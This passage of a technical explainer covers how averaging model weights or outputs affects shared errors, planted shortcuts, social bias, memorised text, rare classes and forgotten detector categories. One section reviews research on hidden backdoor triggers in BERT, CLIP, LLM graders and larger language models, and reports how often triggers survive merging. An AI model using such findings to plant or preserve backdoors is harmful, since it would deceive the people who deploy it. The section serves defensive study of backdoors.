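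The merge kept at least 94% of the errors where both copies gave the same wrong answer. The first copy was wrong on about 140 questions, and the copies disagreed on only 88, so the second must have given the same wrong answer on at least 52. The merge changed at most three of these shared answers. The copies' parameters differed by only about half a percent of their overall size, and for models this similar, the experiment agrees with the theory.

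### Why there is no theorem for distant models

A network with only two parameters shows what can happen when the source models are far apart. It multiplies its input x by a, and then multiplies the result by b, so

f(x) = abx.

Suppose the correct output has the same sign as x. The network is then right when ab is positive and wrong when ab is negative.

Suppose a model with parameters (a, b) computes abx, and the correct output is 0.25x. Models with parameters (2, −1) and (−1, 2) both compute −2x, so they make the same error on every input except zero. Averaging their outputs gives −2x again, as expected from the proof. But averaging their parameters gives (0.5, 0.5), and the merged model computes 0.25x, which is correct for every input.

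The opposite happens with (2, 1) and (−1, −2). Both correctly compute 2x, but their average, (0.5, −0.5), computes −0.25x, which is wrong.

The inequality for two models allows this. The squared distance between (2, −1) and (−1, 2) is 18, and the curvature limit K is 1 for x = 1, so merging can move the output by up to 18/8 = 2.25. Here it moves the output by exactly that much, from −2 to +0.25. The output is the margin in this network, so the shift is slightly more than the margin of 2.

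The lucky repair came from mismatched parameters, not from anything that the two models learned. Changing the signs of both a and b leaves the network's output the same, much as swapping two hidden units does in a larger network, so (−1, 2) computes the same function as (1, −2). Averaging (2, −1) with (1, −2) gives (1.5, −1.5), which computes −2.25x and keeps the error. Mismatched parameters also caused the damage to the pair that was right. After the same sign change, that pair is (2, 1) and (1, 2), which average to (1.5, 1.5) and compute 2.25x.

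When averaging scrambles the internal features of real networks, it is much more likely to break right answers than to fix wrong ones by chance, because a useful model already gets most inputs right. *REPAIR* (2022) describes the error barrier between separately trained networks as typically large, and Frankle and colleagues found the same.

Developers can reduce the mismatch by reordering one network's hidden units to match the other's before averaging. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) tested how close this brings a merged model to an ensemble. They trained 100 wide versions of ResNet-20 separately on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and aligned them in 50 pairs. The most accurate merges were mostly one source model, with only about 10% of the other mixed in. At that ratio, the merged model's logits had moved in a substantially different direction from the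 ensemble's. The merged model was 95.2% accurate, compared with about 95.0% for each source model and 95.8% for the ensemble.

Their counts also show that some errors that both source models make disappear after merging. On 10,000 test images, the merged model corrected an average of about 60 of the nearer source model's errors, and the other source model was also wrong on about 20 of these. The counts don't distinguish images where the sources gave the same wrong answer from images where they gave different wrong answers, so an ensemble might also have corrected some of the 20. The merged model also made about 40 errors on images that the nearer source got right.

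### Expected error over many training runs

The margin proof concerns particular models and one input at a time. Ramé and colleagues also worked out how averaging changes the expected error of a training recipe. Imagine running the recipe many times, with different random seeds, training samples and settings. For M models from this recipe and a squared-error loss, the expected error of their merge is

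bias² + var/M + ((M − 1)/M)cov + O(Δ̄²),

averaged over the test inputs. Each term has a separate meaning:

- The bias is the correct output minus the average output over all possible runs. It measures the error that is typical of the recipe.
- The variance, var, is the average squared difference between one run's output and that average.
- The covariance, cov, measures how far two different runs tend to miss the average in the same direction.
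- The last term, which Ramé and colleagues call locality, accounts for the gap between the merged model and the ensemble. Δ̄² is the expected value of Δ², the squared distance of the farthest source model from the average.

The average of M runs has the same expected output as one run, so the formula's bias term is the same as for one run. The variance of the average is the sum of M variances and M(M − 1) covariances, divided by M², which gives the second and third terms. The result is exact for an output ensemble, and the locality term extends it to a merged model.

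Ignoring the locality term, suppose bias² is 0.20, the variance is 0.10 and the covariance is 0.04. A single model has an expected error of 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. Merging two models lowers it to 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.27, merging five lowers it to 0.252, and merging twenty lowers it to 0.243. Adding more models never brings the error below 0.24, the sum of bias² and the covariance.

Averaging removes only the part of the variance that the runs don't share. If every run gave identical outputs, the covariance would equal the variance and averaging would not help. If the runs' deviations were uncorrelated, the covariance would be zero and the limit would be 0.20. The models need to behave differently to lower the covariance, but have similar parameters to keep the locality term small. Some changes of domain mainly raise the bias, and others mainly raise the variance.

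The bias is the difference between the correct output and the average output over all possible training runs, so two particular models can make a joint error where the bias is small, or both be right where it is large. Suppose the correct output is 1 and any output above 0.5 counts as right. If the average output is 0.8 but two runs both give 0.3, they make a joint error even though the bias is only 0.2. A third run would probably be right. If the average output is 0.4 but two runs give 0.6 and 0.7, both are right despite a bias of 0.6.

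A flaw inherited from a shared pre-trained model can count as bias or as covariance. It counts as bias if the recipe always uses that pre-trained model, because the flaw then affects the average run. It counts as covariance if the pre-trained model is one random choice among many and all the source models share it. Averaging more of these fine-tuned models doesn't remove the flaw in either case, because neither term goes to zero as the number of models grows.

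The formula also assumes that all the source models come from the same recipe, but a zero-shot model and a fine-tuned one don't, and their biases differ. For an output ensemble of two such models, the first term becomes the square of their average bias. The biases partly cancel if one model's output is typically too high and the other's too low, but if both are typically too low, the average is too low as well.

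Averaging can lower the squared error and still give fewer right answers. When most runs of a recipe get an input wrong, their average is more likely to be wrong than a single run is. Suppose the correct output is 1, any output above 0.5 counts as right, and individual runs are normally distributed around 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A single run is then right about 31% of the time. Averaging the outputs of 25 independent runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.04. The expected squared error falls from 0.40 to about 0.36, but the chance of a right answer falls from 31% to 0.6%.

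## What happens to a flaw planted in one source model or in both?

Researchers often struggle to tell whether two models make an error for the same reason. They can avoid this problem by planting a flaw themselves, in one source model or in both, and testing whether it survives merging. Merging usually weakens a flaw planted in one model and preserves a flaw planted in both, but there are exceptions to each pattern.

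### Shortcuts in one model or both

In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) planted shortcuts in BERT, a small language model, while fine-tuning it to label film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted artificial words into some reviews and labelled those reviews by a rule about the words, regardless of the review's content. Under the single-token rule, one artificial word meant "negative" and another meant "positive". Under the ordered-pair rule, the label depended on which of the two words came first. The token-in-context rule worked like the single-token rule, but applied only when a marker word was also present.

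About one in six training reviews followed the rule, and the rest kept their true labels. Each model therefore learned both to judge reviews and to use its shortcut. Zaman and colleagues tested for the shortcut on further reviews labelled by the rule. A model that relies on the shortcut gets nearly all of these right, while a model that ignores the artificial words gets only about half.

They first merged a model trained on the ordered-pair rule with one trained on the token-in-context rule. Both shortcuts had faded by the midpoint between the models, but accuracy on ordinary reviews held steady. Then they trained two models on the token-in-context rule and taught each a second rule that the other did not learn. The shared shortcut survived merging with a small drop, while the unshared ones faded. The comparison is fair because the same merge included both kinds of shortcut.

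Averaging six models, each with a different shortcut, brought accuracy on the shortcut tests down to around chance. The merged model also labelled ordinary reviews significantly better than the individual models. A single model trained on the combined data kept most of the shortcuts, because that data still contained all of them.

Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning*, ran a similar test on images. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and then fine-tuned copies of it with a small coloured patch in the corner of half the images. The patch's colour gave away the class. For other copies they used a patch of black and white noise instead, in the opposite corner. These are the accuracies, in percent, on test images with the coloured patch:

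| Weight of the first model in the merge | First model learned colour, second learned noise | Both models learned colour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| 90% | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 70% | 79.0 | 97.2 |
| 50% | 65.0 | 96.7 |
| 0% | 59.4 | 98.5 |

Without any patch, the models were right on about 61% of images, and the coloured patch raised the accuracy of a model that had learned it by about 38 points. The halfway merge kept roughly 11% of that gain when one source model had learned the colours and 95% when both had.

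The margin formula for averaged outputs helps explain this pattern. Suppose a photograph shows bees at a feeder. The bees subtract 1.5 from the margin of "hummingbird" over "bee" in every model, and the feeder adds 4 in a model that has learned the feeder shortcut. The flawed model therefore has a margin of 2.5 and predicts "hummingbird", while a model without the shortcut has a margin of −1.5. If the flawed model has weight w in an output ensemble, the ensemble's margin is 4w − 1.5, so the error disappears once w falls below 0.375. If both models have learned the shortcut equally well, the margin is 2.5 at every w.

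The same reasoning applies to merged models when their sources are close together, and it explains why a flaw doesn't fade in proportion to its weight. Each image has its own tipping point, which depends on the shortcut's strength and how much other evidence the image contains. In the table, a weight of 90% kept nearly all of the patch's advantage and a weight of 70% kept about half.

One of Zaman and colleagues' tests doesn't fit this explanation. The single-token rule gives the right label for every review that follows the token-in-context rule, so models trained on either rule label those reviews almost perfectly, though they rely on different rules. When Zaman and colleagues interpolated between the two models, accuracy on these reviews dropped partway along the line. Merging had removed some of the answers the models shared, which an output ensemble could not have done because it keeps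 any answer that both models give. Those answers count as correct here only because the planted rule sets the labels. If a review's true label were different, they would be same-answer errors with different causes.

Zaman and colleagues also investigated why shared abilities survive merging. They estimated how strongly each weight affects a model's output and compared these estimates between models, on a scale where 1 means the same weights matter to the same degree. For judging ordinary reviews, which both models could do, the overlap was 0.81 in one pair of models and 0.77 in another. For the shortcuts the models didn't share, the overlap was 0.69 and 0.68. This fits the idea that averaging preserves what two models store in the same weights. But the difference is modest, and they measured it on only 200 reviews. They also didn't measure the overlap for a shortcut that both models had learned.

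### Social bias and memorised text

Artificial words are an unusually simple flaw, so Zaman and colleagues repeated the test with social bias. They trained two BERT models to classify tweets. In the first model's data, men wrote 80% of the tweets with a positive label and women wrote 80% of those with a negative label, while the authors' ages were balanced. The second model's data had the same imbalance between young and old authors, while the sexes were balanced.

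Their main measure, demographic disparity, is the difference between how often a model gives a label to one group and to the other, summed over the labels. With two labels the differences are equal, so a disparity of 0.185 means the shares of tweets labelled positive differ by about 9 percentage points between the groups. Merging the two models reduced the age disparity from 0.185 to 0.063 and the gender disparity from 0.122 to 0.047, while accuracy fell by about half a point.

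These two reductions come from different merges. Zaman and colleagues gave the age-biased model a weight of 0.3 when they measured age bias and 0.4 when they measured gender bias, and chose these weights partly because the resulting bias was low. A developer who needs one model would have to accept a compromise between the two. Merging also exposes each model to the other's bias.

Pooling the training data was competitive with merging in this test. A single model trained on both sets had an age disparity of 0.099, worse than the merged model's, but its gender disparity of 0.033 was better, and it was about two points more accurate. Pooling works here because each set is balanced on the attribute that is skewed in the other, whereas the shortcut rules had no balanced data to offset them. If the sets are equal in size, combining them turns an 80:20 split into 65:35.

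The third test concerned memorised text. Zaman and colleagues fine-tuned each copy of GPT-2 on 3,000 news articles, 1,000 of which were the same for every copy. They measured memorisation with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the original GPT-2 gives to a text divided by the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to it. A ratio of 1 means fine-tuning has not made the text more likely, and a lower ratio means the model has memorised it more.

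| Models in the merge | Ratio for articles that one model trained on | Ratio for articles that all trained on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no merging) | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

Adding models to the merge steadily weakened the memory of articles that only one of them had trained on, but barely affected the memory of articles they had all trained on. Zaman and colleagues write that merging enhances shared knowledge, but by this measure merging weakened it very slightly. The merged models still remembered the unshared articles better than text that none of the source models had seen, which matters if the aim is to protect personal information.

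### Diluting a hidden trigger

Security researchers have tested the same effect as a defence. An attacker can train a model to give a chosen answer whenever a hidden trigger, such as a certain phrase, appears in the input. The model otherwise behaves normally, so someone who downloads it may not notice. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, proposed merging a suspect model with others of the same kind. They tested this on BERT models that label film reviews, and measured how often the trigger produced the attacker's answer. These are the results for one trigger:

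| Model | Weight of the model with this trigger | Trigger's success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed model alone | 100% | 100% |
| Merged with a clean model | 50% | 59.3% |
| Merged with four models that have other triggers | 20% | 17.3% |
| Merged with those four and the clean model | 17% | 12.7% |
| Clean model alone | 0% | 8.6% |

The clean model sometimes gives the attacker's answer by mistake, so its rate is 8.6% rather than zero. Merging can achieve a rate of roughly 8.6% at best.

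Surprisingly, merging with four flawed partners worked better than merging with one clean partner, probably because the larger merge gave the trigger much less weight. The four partners were also clean with respect to this trigger, because none of them had learned it.

The choice and number of clean partners also matter, as does training time. Arora and colleagues also used clean partners trained on reviews from other sources. With one such partner, again at equal weight, the trigger's success rate ranged from 78.0% to 99.5%, so one of the partners barely helped. With three, it fell to 13.1%. When the flawed model had trained for three times as long as its clean partner, the success rate after merging was 67.3%, well above the other combinations of training times they tried. Longer training probably made the flaw harder for the partner to overcome.

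Merging also removed most of the triggers' effect in larger language models with about 7 billion parameters. Merging only a few models may not be enough against newer attacks, though. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one attack on language models still succeeded 91.7% of the time after averaging two models and 87.5% after averaging three, but only 16.7% after averaging four and never after averaging six or seven.

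### Does the merging rule matter?

Arora and colleagues compared plain averaging with two more elaborate rules. Fisher merging gives each parameter more weight in the models whose outputs depend on it most. TIES discards small changes from fine-tuning and, where models changed a parameter in opposite directions, chooses one direction before combining the rest. On film reviews, merging the five flawed models and the clean one left an average trigger success of 23.1% with plain averaging, 23.5% with Fisher merging and 22.8% with TIES. The gaps between rules were larger on three other text collections, up to about six percentage points, and no rule was best on all of them.

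Merging rules can give very different results when the source models do different jobs. In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) merged six CLIP models, each fine-tuned for a different image task, after planting triggers in two of them. On the two affected tasks, the triggers worked on average 93.1% of the time after plain averaging, 59.6% after Fisher merging and 99.4% after TIES. Fisher merging still failed on one of these tasks, where the trigger worked 94.6% of the time, compared with 24.5% on the other.

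These flaws had less weight than in Arora and colleagues' two-model merges, yet they survived better. One probable reason is that no other source model had been trained on the affected tasks, so nothing in the merge counteracted the flaw. Further results from Yang and colleagues support this. When they added a clean model for each affected task, trigger success over all six tasks after plain averaging fell from 53.8% to 29.5%, close to the 24.8% for six clean models used separately.

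A flaw can even spread to tasks its own source model was never used for. In the original six-model merge, the model for reading house numbers was clean and, on its own, gave the attacker's answer for 36.2% of images with a trigger. After plain averaging, the merged model did so for 73.2%. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) found the same effect with another attack, which raised average success on tasks other than the attacker's target from 55.6% to 69.6%. In these cases, merging adds errors on inputs that one source model often got right.

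### The same trigger in both models

Arora and colleagues' five flawed models all had different triggers, so their success doesn't show what happens when two source models have the same one. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *BadJudge*, using language models that grade other models' answers. One grader scores an answer from 1 to 5, and the other picks the better of two answers. They planted the same trigger in both so that they would favor any answer containing it, then merged the graders with equal weights.

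In the strongest version of the attack, the scoring grader gave top marks to 93.8% of answers with the trigger, and the merged model gave top marks to none. On the other task, the choosing grader preferred the answer with the trigger 95.0% of the time, compared with 58.8% for the merged model and 22.5% for a grader without the planted flaw. Merging therefore removed the shared flaw completely in scoring but only about half of its effect in choosing.

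This is not a clear exception to the rule that shared flaws survive, because the two graders shared the trigger but not the response. One had learned to write a high score and the other to choose an answer. Fine-tuning may therefore have changed their weights in largely different ways, much as with the single-token and token-in-context models. Tong and colleagues attribute the repair to dilution, but they take that explanation from work in which only one source model is flawed, and it doesn't account for a merge in which both are. Their tests used only 80 prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

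Hess and colleagues' coloured patches are a cleaner test because both models had learned the same patch and the same response to it. The flaw survived merging almost unchanged. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) found in *Backdoor Vectors* that similar triggers can even strengthen each other when developers add the corresponding weight changes together, though simply averaging several of these changes gave little gain over using one.

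### Useful knowledge fades too

Averaging treats flaws and skills alike. The coloured patch was a misleading shortcut, but a useful clue that only one model had learned could fade in the same way. For example, when Khan and colleagues merged four specialists, the merged model kept only about half of each one's gain in its own skill. *FREE-Merging* (2024) points out that the loss Zaman and colleagues put to good use is a problem for developers who merge models to combine their abilities. A merged model can also lose what one source had learned about rare cases.

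How much of a planted flaw fades depends partly on how the source models are related. Hess and colleagues also trained one model on the coloured patches and then on the noise patches, and merged the two successive checkpoints with equal weight. The merged model was right on 79.7% of images with the coloured patch, compared with 65.0% when the two models were trained separately. Merging successive checkpoints preserves more of what was learned earlier, useful or not.

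Merging is much less likely to remove what all the source models inherited from their common base. *MergeBench* (2025), a comparison of merging methods for language models, found that merged models kept the base model's general knowledge better than models trained on several tasks at once. The less a model changed from the base, the more of this knowledge it kept. The base model's misconceptions probably persist in the same way.

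All these experiments are a limited guide to ordinary errors. Most of the models are small or several years old. The planted flaws are also tidier than natural ones, because the researchers made them either present or absent. Two real models may share a weakness to different degrees, or have weaknesses that only partly overlap.

Zaman and colleagues state that merging can reduce a flaw only when the source models don't share it. That condition is hard to meet when the models have the same training data. For example, two models fine-tuned on ImageNet may well both learn the feeder shortcut, and merging them would then probably keep it.

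## What does merging do for rare classes?

Merging two models trained on the same unbalanced data often does little for a rare class, because both models tend to mistake it for the same common one. A simple correction to one model's logits can help more. Merging can help when the models' errors vary between training runs, or when one source model, often the pre-trained one, still recognizes the class.

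### Why scarcity produces the same wrong answer

Suppose cats make up 50% of a collection of wildlife photographs and lynxes 1%. A classifier trained on it learns what each animal looks like and how common it is. The frequencies help when a picture is unclear, because "cat" is then the safer guess. But they also make the classifier more likely to mislabel unclear pictures of lynxes as "cat".

Two models trained on this collection learn the same frequencies, so both favor common animals. When they misidentify a lynx, both will tend to choose the common animal that looks most like it. Averaging their outputs cannot repair this same-answer error.

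Suppose two models classify a blurred photograph of a lynx. The first gives "cat" a logit of 5.0 and "lynx" 3.0, while the second gives them 4.6 and 2.2. Averaging the logits equally gives 4.8 and 2.6, so "cat" still leads by 2.2.

Bayes' rule explains where this lead comes from. The probability of a class given a picture is proportional to the probability of the picture given the class, multiplied by the frequency of the class. In logarithms, an accurate model's logit for class y is therefore

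f_y(x) = ln P(x | y) + ln π_y + a constant,

where π_y is the class's share of the training data and the constant is the same for every class. The first term is the evidence in the picture, and ln π_y depends only on how common the class is.

Averaging two models' logits averages their evidence but leaves ln π_y unchanged for any α, because that term is the same in both models. In the example, the term favors "cat" over "lynx" by ln 0.50 − ln 0.01 = ln 50, or about 3.9. Since "cat" leads by only 2.2, the evidence in the picture favors "lynx" by about 1.7.

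### Correcting for class frequency

The remedy is to subtract the frequency term. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-tail learning via logit adjustment*, describe two ways to do this. One leaves the trained model alone and predicts the class with the highest value of

f_y(x) − τ ln π_y,

where τ sets the strength of the correction and τ = 1 removes the whole term. For the averaged logits, this gives "cat" 5.5 and "lynx" 7.2. The correction also works without a second model. The first model's logits become 5.7 and 7.6, and the second's become 5.3 and 6.8, so each of them now answers "lynx" on its own.

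The other way is to add ln π_y to each logit in the training loss and leave it out when the model makes predictions. The added term supplies the preference for common classes, so the network's own logits don't have to learn it.

The correction can be large. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) describes its use on a collection with 6,472 pictures of the most common snake and 5 of the rarest, so their frequency terms differ by about 7.2.

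Logit adjustment also introduces errors, though. A lead of 2.2 means that the averaged model gives "cat" about nine times the probability of "lynx". If its probabilities are accurate and new pictures contain the same mix of animals, "cat" is the right answer for about nine in ten such pictures of the two animals. The correction changes all ten answers to "lynx", which makes about one right and nine wrong. As the survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) explains, logit adjustment minimizes the average per-class error, which counts lynxes as heavily as cats. It therefore suits a developer who must not miss lynxes, but not one who wants the most right answers overall.

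### When the features are missing

Menon and colleagues distinguish two difficulties with unbalanced data. Models may predict common classes too often, and rare classes are hard to learn from a few examples. Subtracting class frequencies addresses only the first. It changes the gap between the "cat" and "lynx" logits by the same amount on every picture, so it cannot separate two pictures that have the same logits.

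If a model has learned nothing that distinguishes lynxes from cats, its logit for "cat" exceeds its logit for "lynx" by 3.9 on every picture of either animal. Subtracting 3.9 from the "cat" logit then produces a tie, and subtracting more makes the model label every cat a lynx. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) makes the related criticism that methods that shift the logits after training leave the network's internal features uncorrected.

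It isn't clear how often the features are the problem. *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* reports that unbalanced data "might not be an issue" for learning good features. If so, correcting the last layer could be enough. But accuracy on rare classes can remain far below accuracy on common ones even with that correction. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested the correction together with a new way of varying the training images, on a version of CIFAR-100 whose most common class had 100 times as many training images as its rarest. Accuracy was 62.4% on the common classes and 26.1% on the rare ones.

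Fine-tuning can also damage the features of rare classes. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet-LT, an unbalanced version of ImageNet with between 5 and 1,280 images per class. Although they used the logit-adjusted loss throughout, fine-tuning the whole network raised accuracy on common classes and lowered it on rare ones. Overall accuracy was 72.9%, compared with 73.5% when they trained only the last layer. On a similar dataset of place photographs, the figures were 46.4% and 48.5%.

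Their explanation is that full fine-tuning fits the few training images of a rare class too closely. New images of that class then have a different spread of features, and the model underestimates how well they match the class. Logit adjustment assumes that a class's training images and new images have the same spread of features, so it cannot correct this. Fine-tuning only about 0.1% to 2% of the parameters worked better. Two models that both fit the same five lynx photographs too closely would probably fail to recognize many of the same new lynxes, and averaging the models would keep those errors.

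The training frequencies may also be the wrong amount to subtract, because a trained model's bias toward each class can differ from them. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) replaces them with the average probability that the model gives to each class. This raised the accuracy of six existing methods on ImageNet-LT by 0.2 to 1.5 points. It could also help after a merge, since the merged model's bias may not match the class frequencies in either source's training data.

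### Errors that vary between training runs

Some errors on rare classes come from accidents of training rather than from a preference that all models share. When a class has few examples, a model's answer can depend on details such as the order of the training images. Averaging can remove errors of this kind.

Suppose that, on a photograph of a lynx, the margin of "lynx" over "cat" has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 across training runs. A single run then answers "lynx" about 69% of the time. Averaging the outputs of 20 independent runs keeps the mean at 0.5 but cuts the standard deviation to 0.22, so the ensemble is right about 99% of the time. On a clear picture of a cat, where the right class leads by 3 on average, a single run is right 99.9% of the time, so averaging barely improves accuracy.

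If the mean is negative, averaging makes a right answer less likely, as in the earlier example of an input that most runs get wrong. Logit adjustment moves the mean, while averaging reduces the spread around it.

Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023), in *FAIR-Ensemble*, found large gains of this kind on the classes where a single model did worst. They trained 20 image classifiers with the same architecture, settings and data, changing only the random elements of training, and averaged their outputs. These are some of their accuracies, in percent:

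| Test | Single model | Ensemble of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, ten best classes | 92.4 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ten worst classes | 50.7 | 58.3 |
| TinyImageNet, ten best classes | 86.2 | 87.4 |
| TinyImageNet, ten worst classes | 22.0 | 28.1 |
| Hair color in portraits, average | 92.0 | 94.0 |
| Hair color in portraits, blond men | 9.4 | 21.8 |

Average accuracy stopped rising after four or five models, but accuracy on the worst classes kept improving with up to 50.

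The first four rows concern difficult classes, not rare ones, because CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet have equal numbers of training images in every class. They may also exaggerate the gain. Ko and colleagues chose the ten classes on which a single model was least accurate, and that model probably did badly on some of them by chance. An ensemble would look better on those classes even if it had no special advantage there. Chance can't explain the whole gain, because the ten best classes also improved, and the same selection effect should have made them look worse.

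Blond men are a better test of rarity, as they made up only about 0.9% of the portraits. The ensemble more than doubled accuracy on them but still got 78% wrong. The task had only two answers, blond or dark, so the ensemble could not correct errors that all 20 models made, and its gains must have come from men whom at least one model labelled correctly.

Ko and colleagues attribute the pattern to how often two models disagree. On TinyImageNet, pairs of ResNet-18 models gave different answers for 9% of images in the best classes and 33% in the worst. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 8% and 40%. They conclude that the errors in the worst classes do not come from a systematic failure.

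Their own numbers suggest this is too optimistic for TinyImageNet. If two models disagree on 33% of images in the worst classes, they agree on 67%. But a single ResNet-18 was right on only about 17% of those images, so a typical pair must have given the same wrong answer on at least roughly half of them. On CIFAR-100, where a single model was right on about 50%, the same calculation gives a minimum of only about 10%. The ensemble of 20 raised accuracy in the worst classes by about 9 points on CIFAR-100 and 8 on TinyImageNet, so most of the errors on TinyImageNet remained.

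### Which groups gain most from an ensemble?

The group that does worst doesn't always gain the most from ensembling. In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained 1,000 models on faces and chest X-rays and compared ensembles of ten with their individual members. The ensembles were better on average in all 15 tasks, but the group that was already ahead often gained more.

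In a task that labeled people as under 40 or not, an ensemble was 2.2 points more accurate than a single model on average, but the gap between how often it gave men and women the positive label also widened by 2.2 points. The ensemble found more of the men who truly had that label but no more of the women, although it made fewer false positives among women. In some other tasks, the gap between groups narrowed slightly.

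The study helps explain when averaging works, though it doesn't measure scarcity directly because these groups were not necessarily rare. Schweighofer and colleagues found that the gap changed most when the models disagreed much more about one group than about the other. They then produced the effect deliberately with pictures of shirts and T-shirts. Each input in one group showed the same picture twice, while each input in the other showed two different pictures of the same kind of garment. Different models could learn to rely on different pictures only in the second group, and ensembling improved accuracy only for that group.

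This agrees with Ko and colleagues' explanation, even though the two studies reach different conclusions about fairness. A rare class gains if scarcity makes the models' answers unstable, but gains little if scarcity makes all of them confidently choose the same common class.

Schweighofer and colleagues also found a remedy similar to logit adjustment. They gave each group its own threshold for the positive label, which brought the gap back to the level of the individual models while keeping the ensemble's extra accuracy. The method requires knowing each person's group.

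Both studies tested only output ensembles. Their results may not carry over to merging, because models that are close enough to merge usually share starting weights and disagree less. However, Ko and colleagues got about as much variation from changing only the order of the training data as from changing every random element, while different starting weights added little. Models with the same starting weights can therefore still make different errors. But these were full training runs, and a short fine-tuning run may produce less variation.

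### Results for merged weights

WiSE-FT provides some evidence about merging itself. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, the halfway merge had a macro F1 about 6 points higher than the fine-tuned model's, as described earlier. Wortsman and colleagues also tested familiar cameras, and satellite images from several regions of the world:

| Test | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Merged, α = 0.5 |
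| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wildlife, familiar cameras (macro F1) | 15.1 | 52.1 | 55.8 |
| Satellite images, familiar conditions (accuracy, %) | 28.0 | 73.3 | 73.0 |
| Satellite images, new conditions, worst region (accuracy, %) | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

The worst region gained 3.5 points, although accuracy under familiar conditions fell slightly. Neither one region's score nor macro F1, which averages over all species, can show that the rarest classes improved.

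Class frequencies may explain part of the wildlife gain. The zero-shot model never trained on the camera photographs, so it didn't learn how common each species is in them. If it has no bias between cats and lynxes, averaging its logits equally with those of a model biased toward cats by 3.9 cuts the bias to about 2. Merging would then act partly as a weak form of logit adjustment. One could test this by applying logit adjustment to the fine-tuned model alone and comparing the result with the merge.

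The best α probably depends on how many examples a class has. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer of CLIP with between 1 and 50 images per class, and averaged the results over seven datasets. With one image per class, the zero-shot model beat the fine-tuned one, and merges close to the zero-shot model did well. With more images, larger values of α worked better. Within each test, every class had the same number of images. An unbalanced dataset has some classes with few images and others with many, so a single α has to be a compromise between them.

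### When the pre-trained model still recognizes the class

In the extreme case, a rare class has no fine-tuning examples. The pre-trained model may still be right on examples of that class that the fine-tuned model now gets wrong, and merging could recover those correct predictions.

In September 2026, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Losing the name before the box*, measured this in object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a picture and name them. They fine-tuned four detectors on small collections of 247 images each, including one of objects on a table and one of car parts and damage. They then tested them on 21,861 everyday objects from categories that the table collection's list of classes left out. An object counted as covered if at least one of the detector's top 300 boxes overlapped it well enough, whatever name the detector gave it. These are the percentages of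 objects covered at the looser of two overlap thresholds:

| Detector | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned on table objects | Fine-tuned on car parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.1 | 85.1 | 78.7 |
| OWLv2 | 98.0 | 78.0 | not tested |
| RF-DETR | 98.5 | 97.2 | 92.6 |
| YOLOX | 92.1 | 82.3 | 74.1 |

The usual test for the new task contains none of the forgotten objects, so it can't detect these losses. OWLv2's score on table objects rose from 63.8 to 79.8 while the model was losing coverage of everything else.

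OWLv2's ability to name objects declined far more. On the everyday objects, its average precision, a score that requires both the right box and the right name, fell from 55.6 to 7.2. This comparison was possible only for OWLv2, because the other three models had replaced the layer that names objects.

Bui and colleagues also used a larger set of 752 categories to see which ones three of the detectors lost in fine-tuning. Coverage fell by 2.8 to 9.3 points for the 61 categories that the models had learned to detect in pre-training, and rose by 2.5 to 4.5 points for the other 691. Fine-tuning had therefore damaged existing abilities that the pre-trained weights still contained.

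The three detectors tended to lose the same categories, even though they had different architectures and separate pre-training. After allowing for each detector's original coverage, the correlations between their losses ranged from 0.18 to 0.58. Two fine-tuned copies of one detector would probably share many losses too, so merging them looks less promising than merging one with the pre-trained model.

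Bui and colleagues merged every detector except OWLv2 with its pre-trained version, using a mix of 25% pre-trained and 75% fine-tuned. Coverage improved for all three detectors on both collections, and accuracy on the new task fell by at most 2.5 points. Judging from their figures, merging YOLOX recovered roughly 6 of the 10 points lost after training on table objects, and 10 of the 18 lost after training on car parts.

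Some networks store running statistics of their internal values and use them to rescale later inputs. An ordinary weight average may leave these statistics out. Mixing them as well as the weights accounted for over half of YOLOX's recovery on the table collection and about a third on the car collection.

The 25% share of pre-trained weights also mattered. YOLOX scored 80.7 on table objects after fine-tuning and 80.0 after this merge, but only 66.6 with an equal mixture, which had worked well for WiSE-FT.

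A small share of the pre-trained weights may be enough because, in most cases, the fine-tuned detector still drew a suitable box but ranked it too low. YOLOX produces 8,400 candidate boxes for each image. When Bui and colleagues counted all of them instead of the top 300, the loss on three runs shrank from 10.5 to 0.8 points for table objects and from 17.8 to 2.4 for car parts.

Merging restored only the boxes around objects, and the merged detectors had no names for the missing categories. Bui and colleagues did not try merging on OWLv2, so their experiment doesn't show whether it would also restore the ability to name a forgotten object.

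Merging can't recover a class that the pre-trained model never learned. Shi and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP could sort pictures from iNaturalist, which covers 8,142 species, into broad groups of living things but was poor at telling the species apart. If the fine-tuned model has also learned little about a species from a handful of pictures, the two models have little knowledge of that species to combine.

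## What does merging do under a change of domain?

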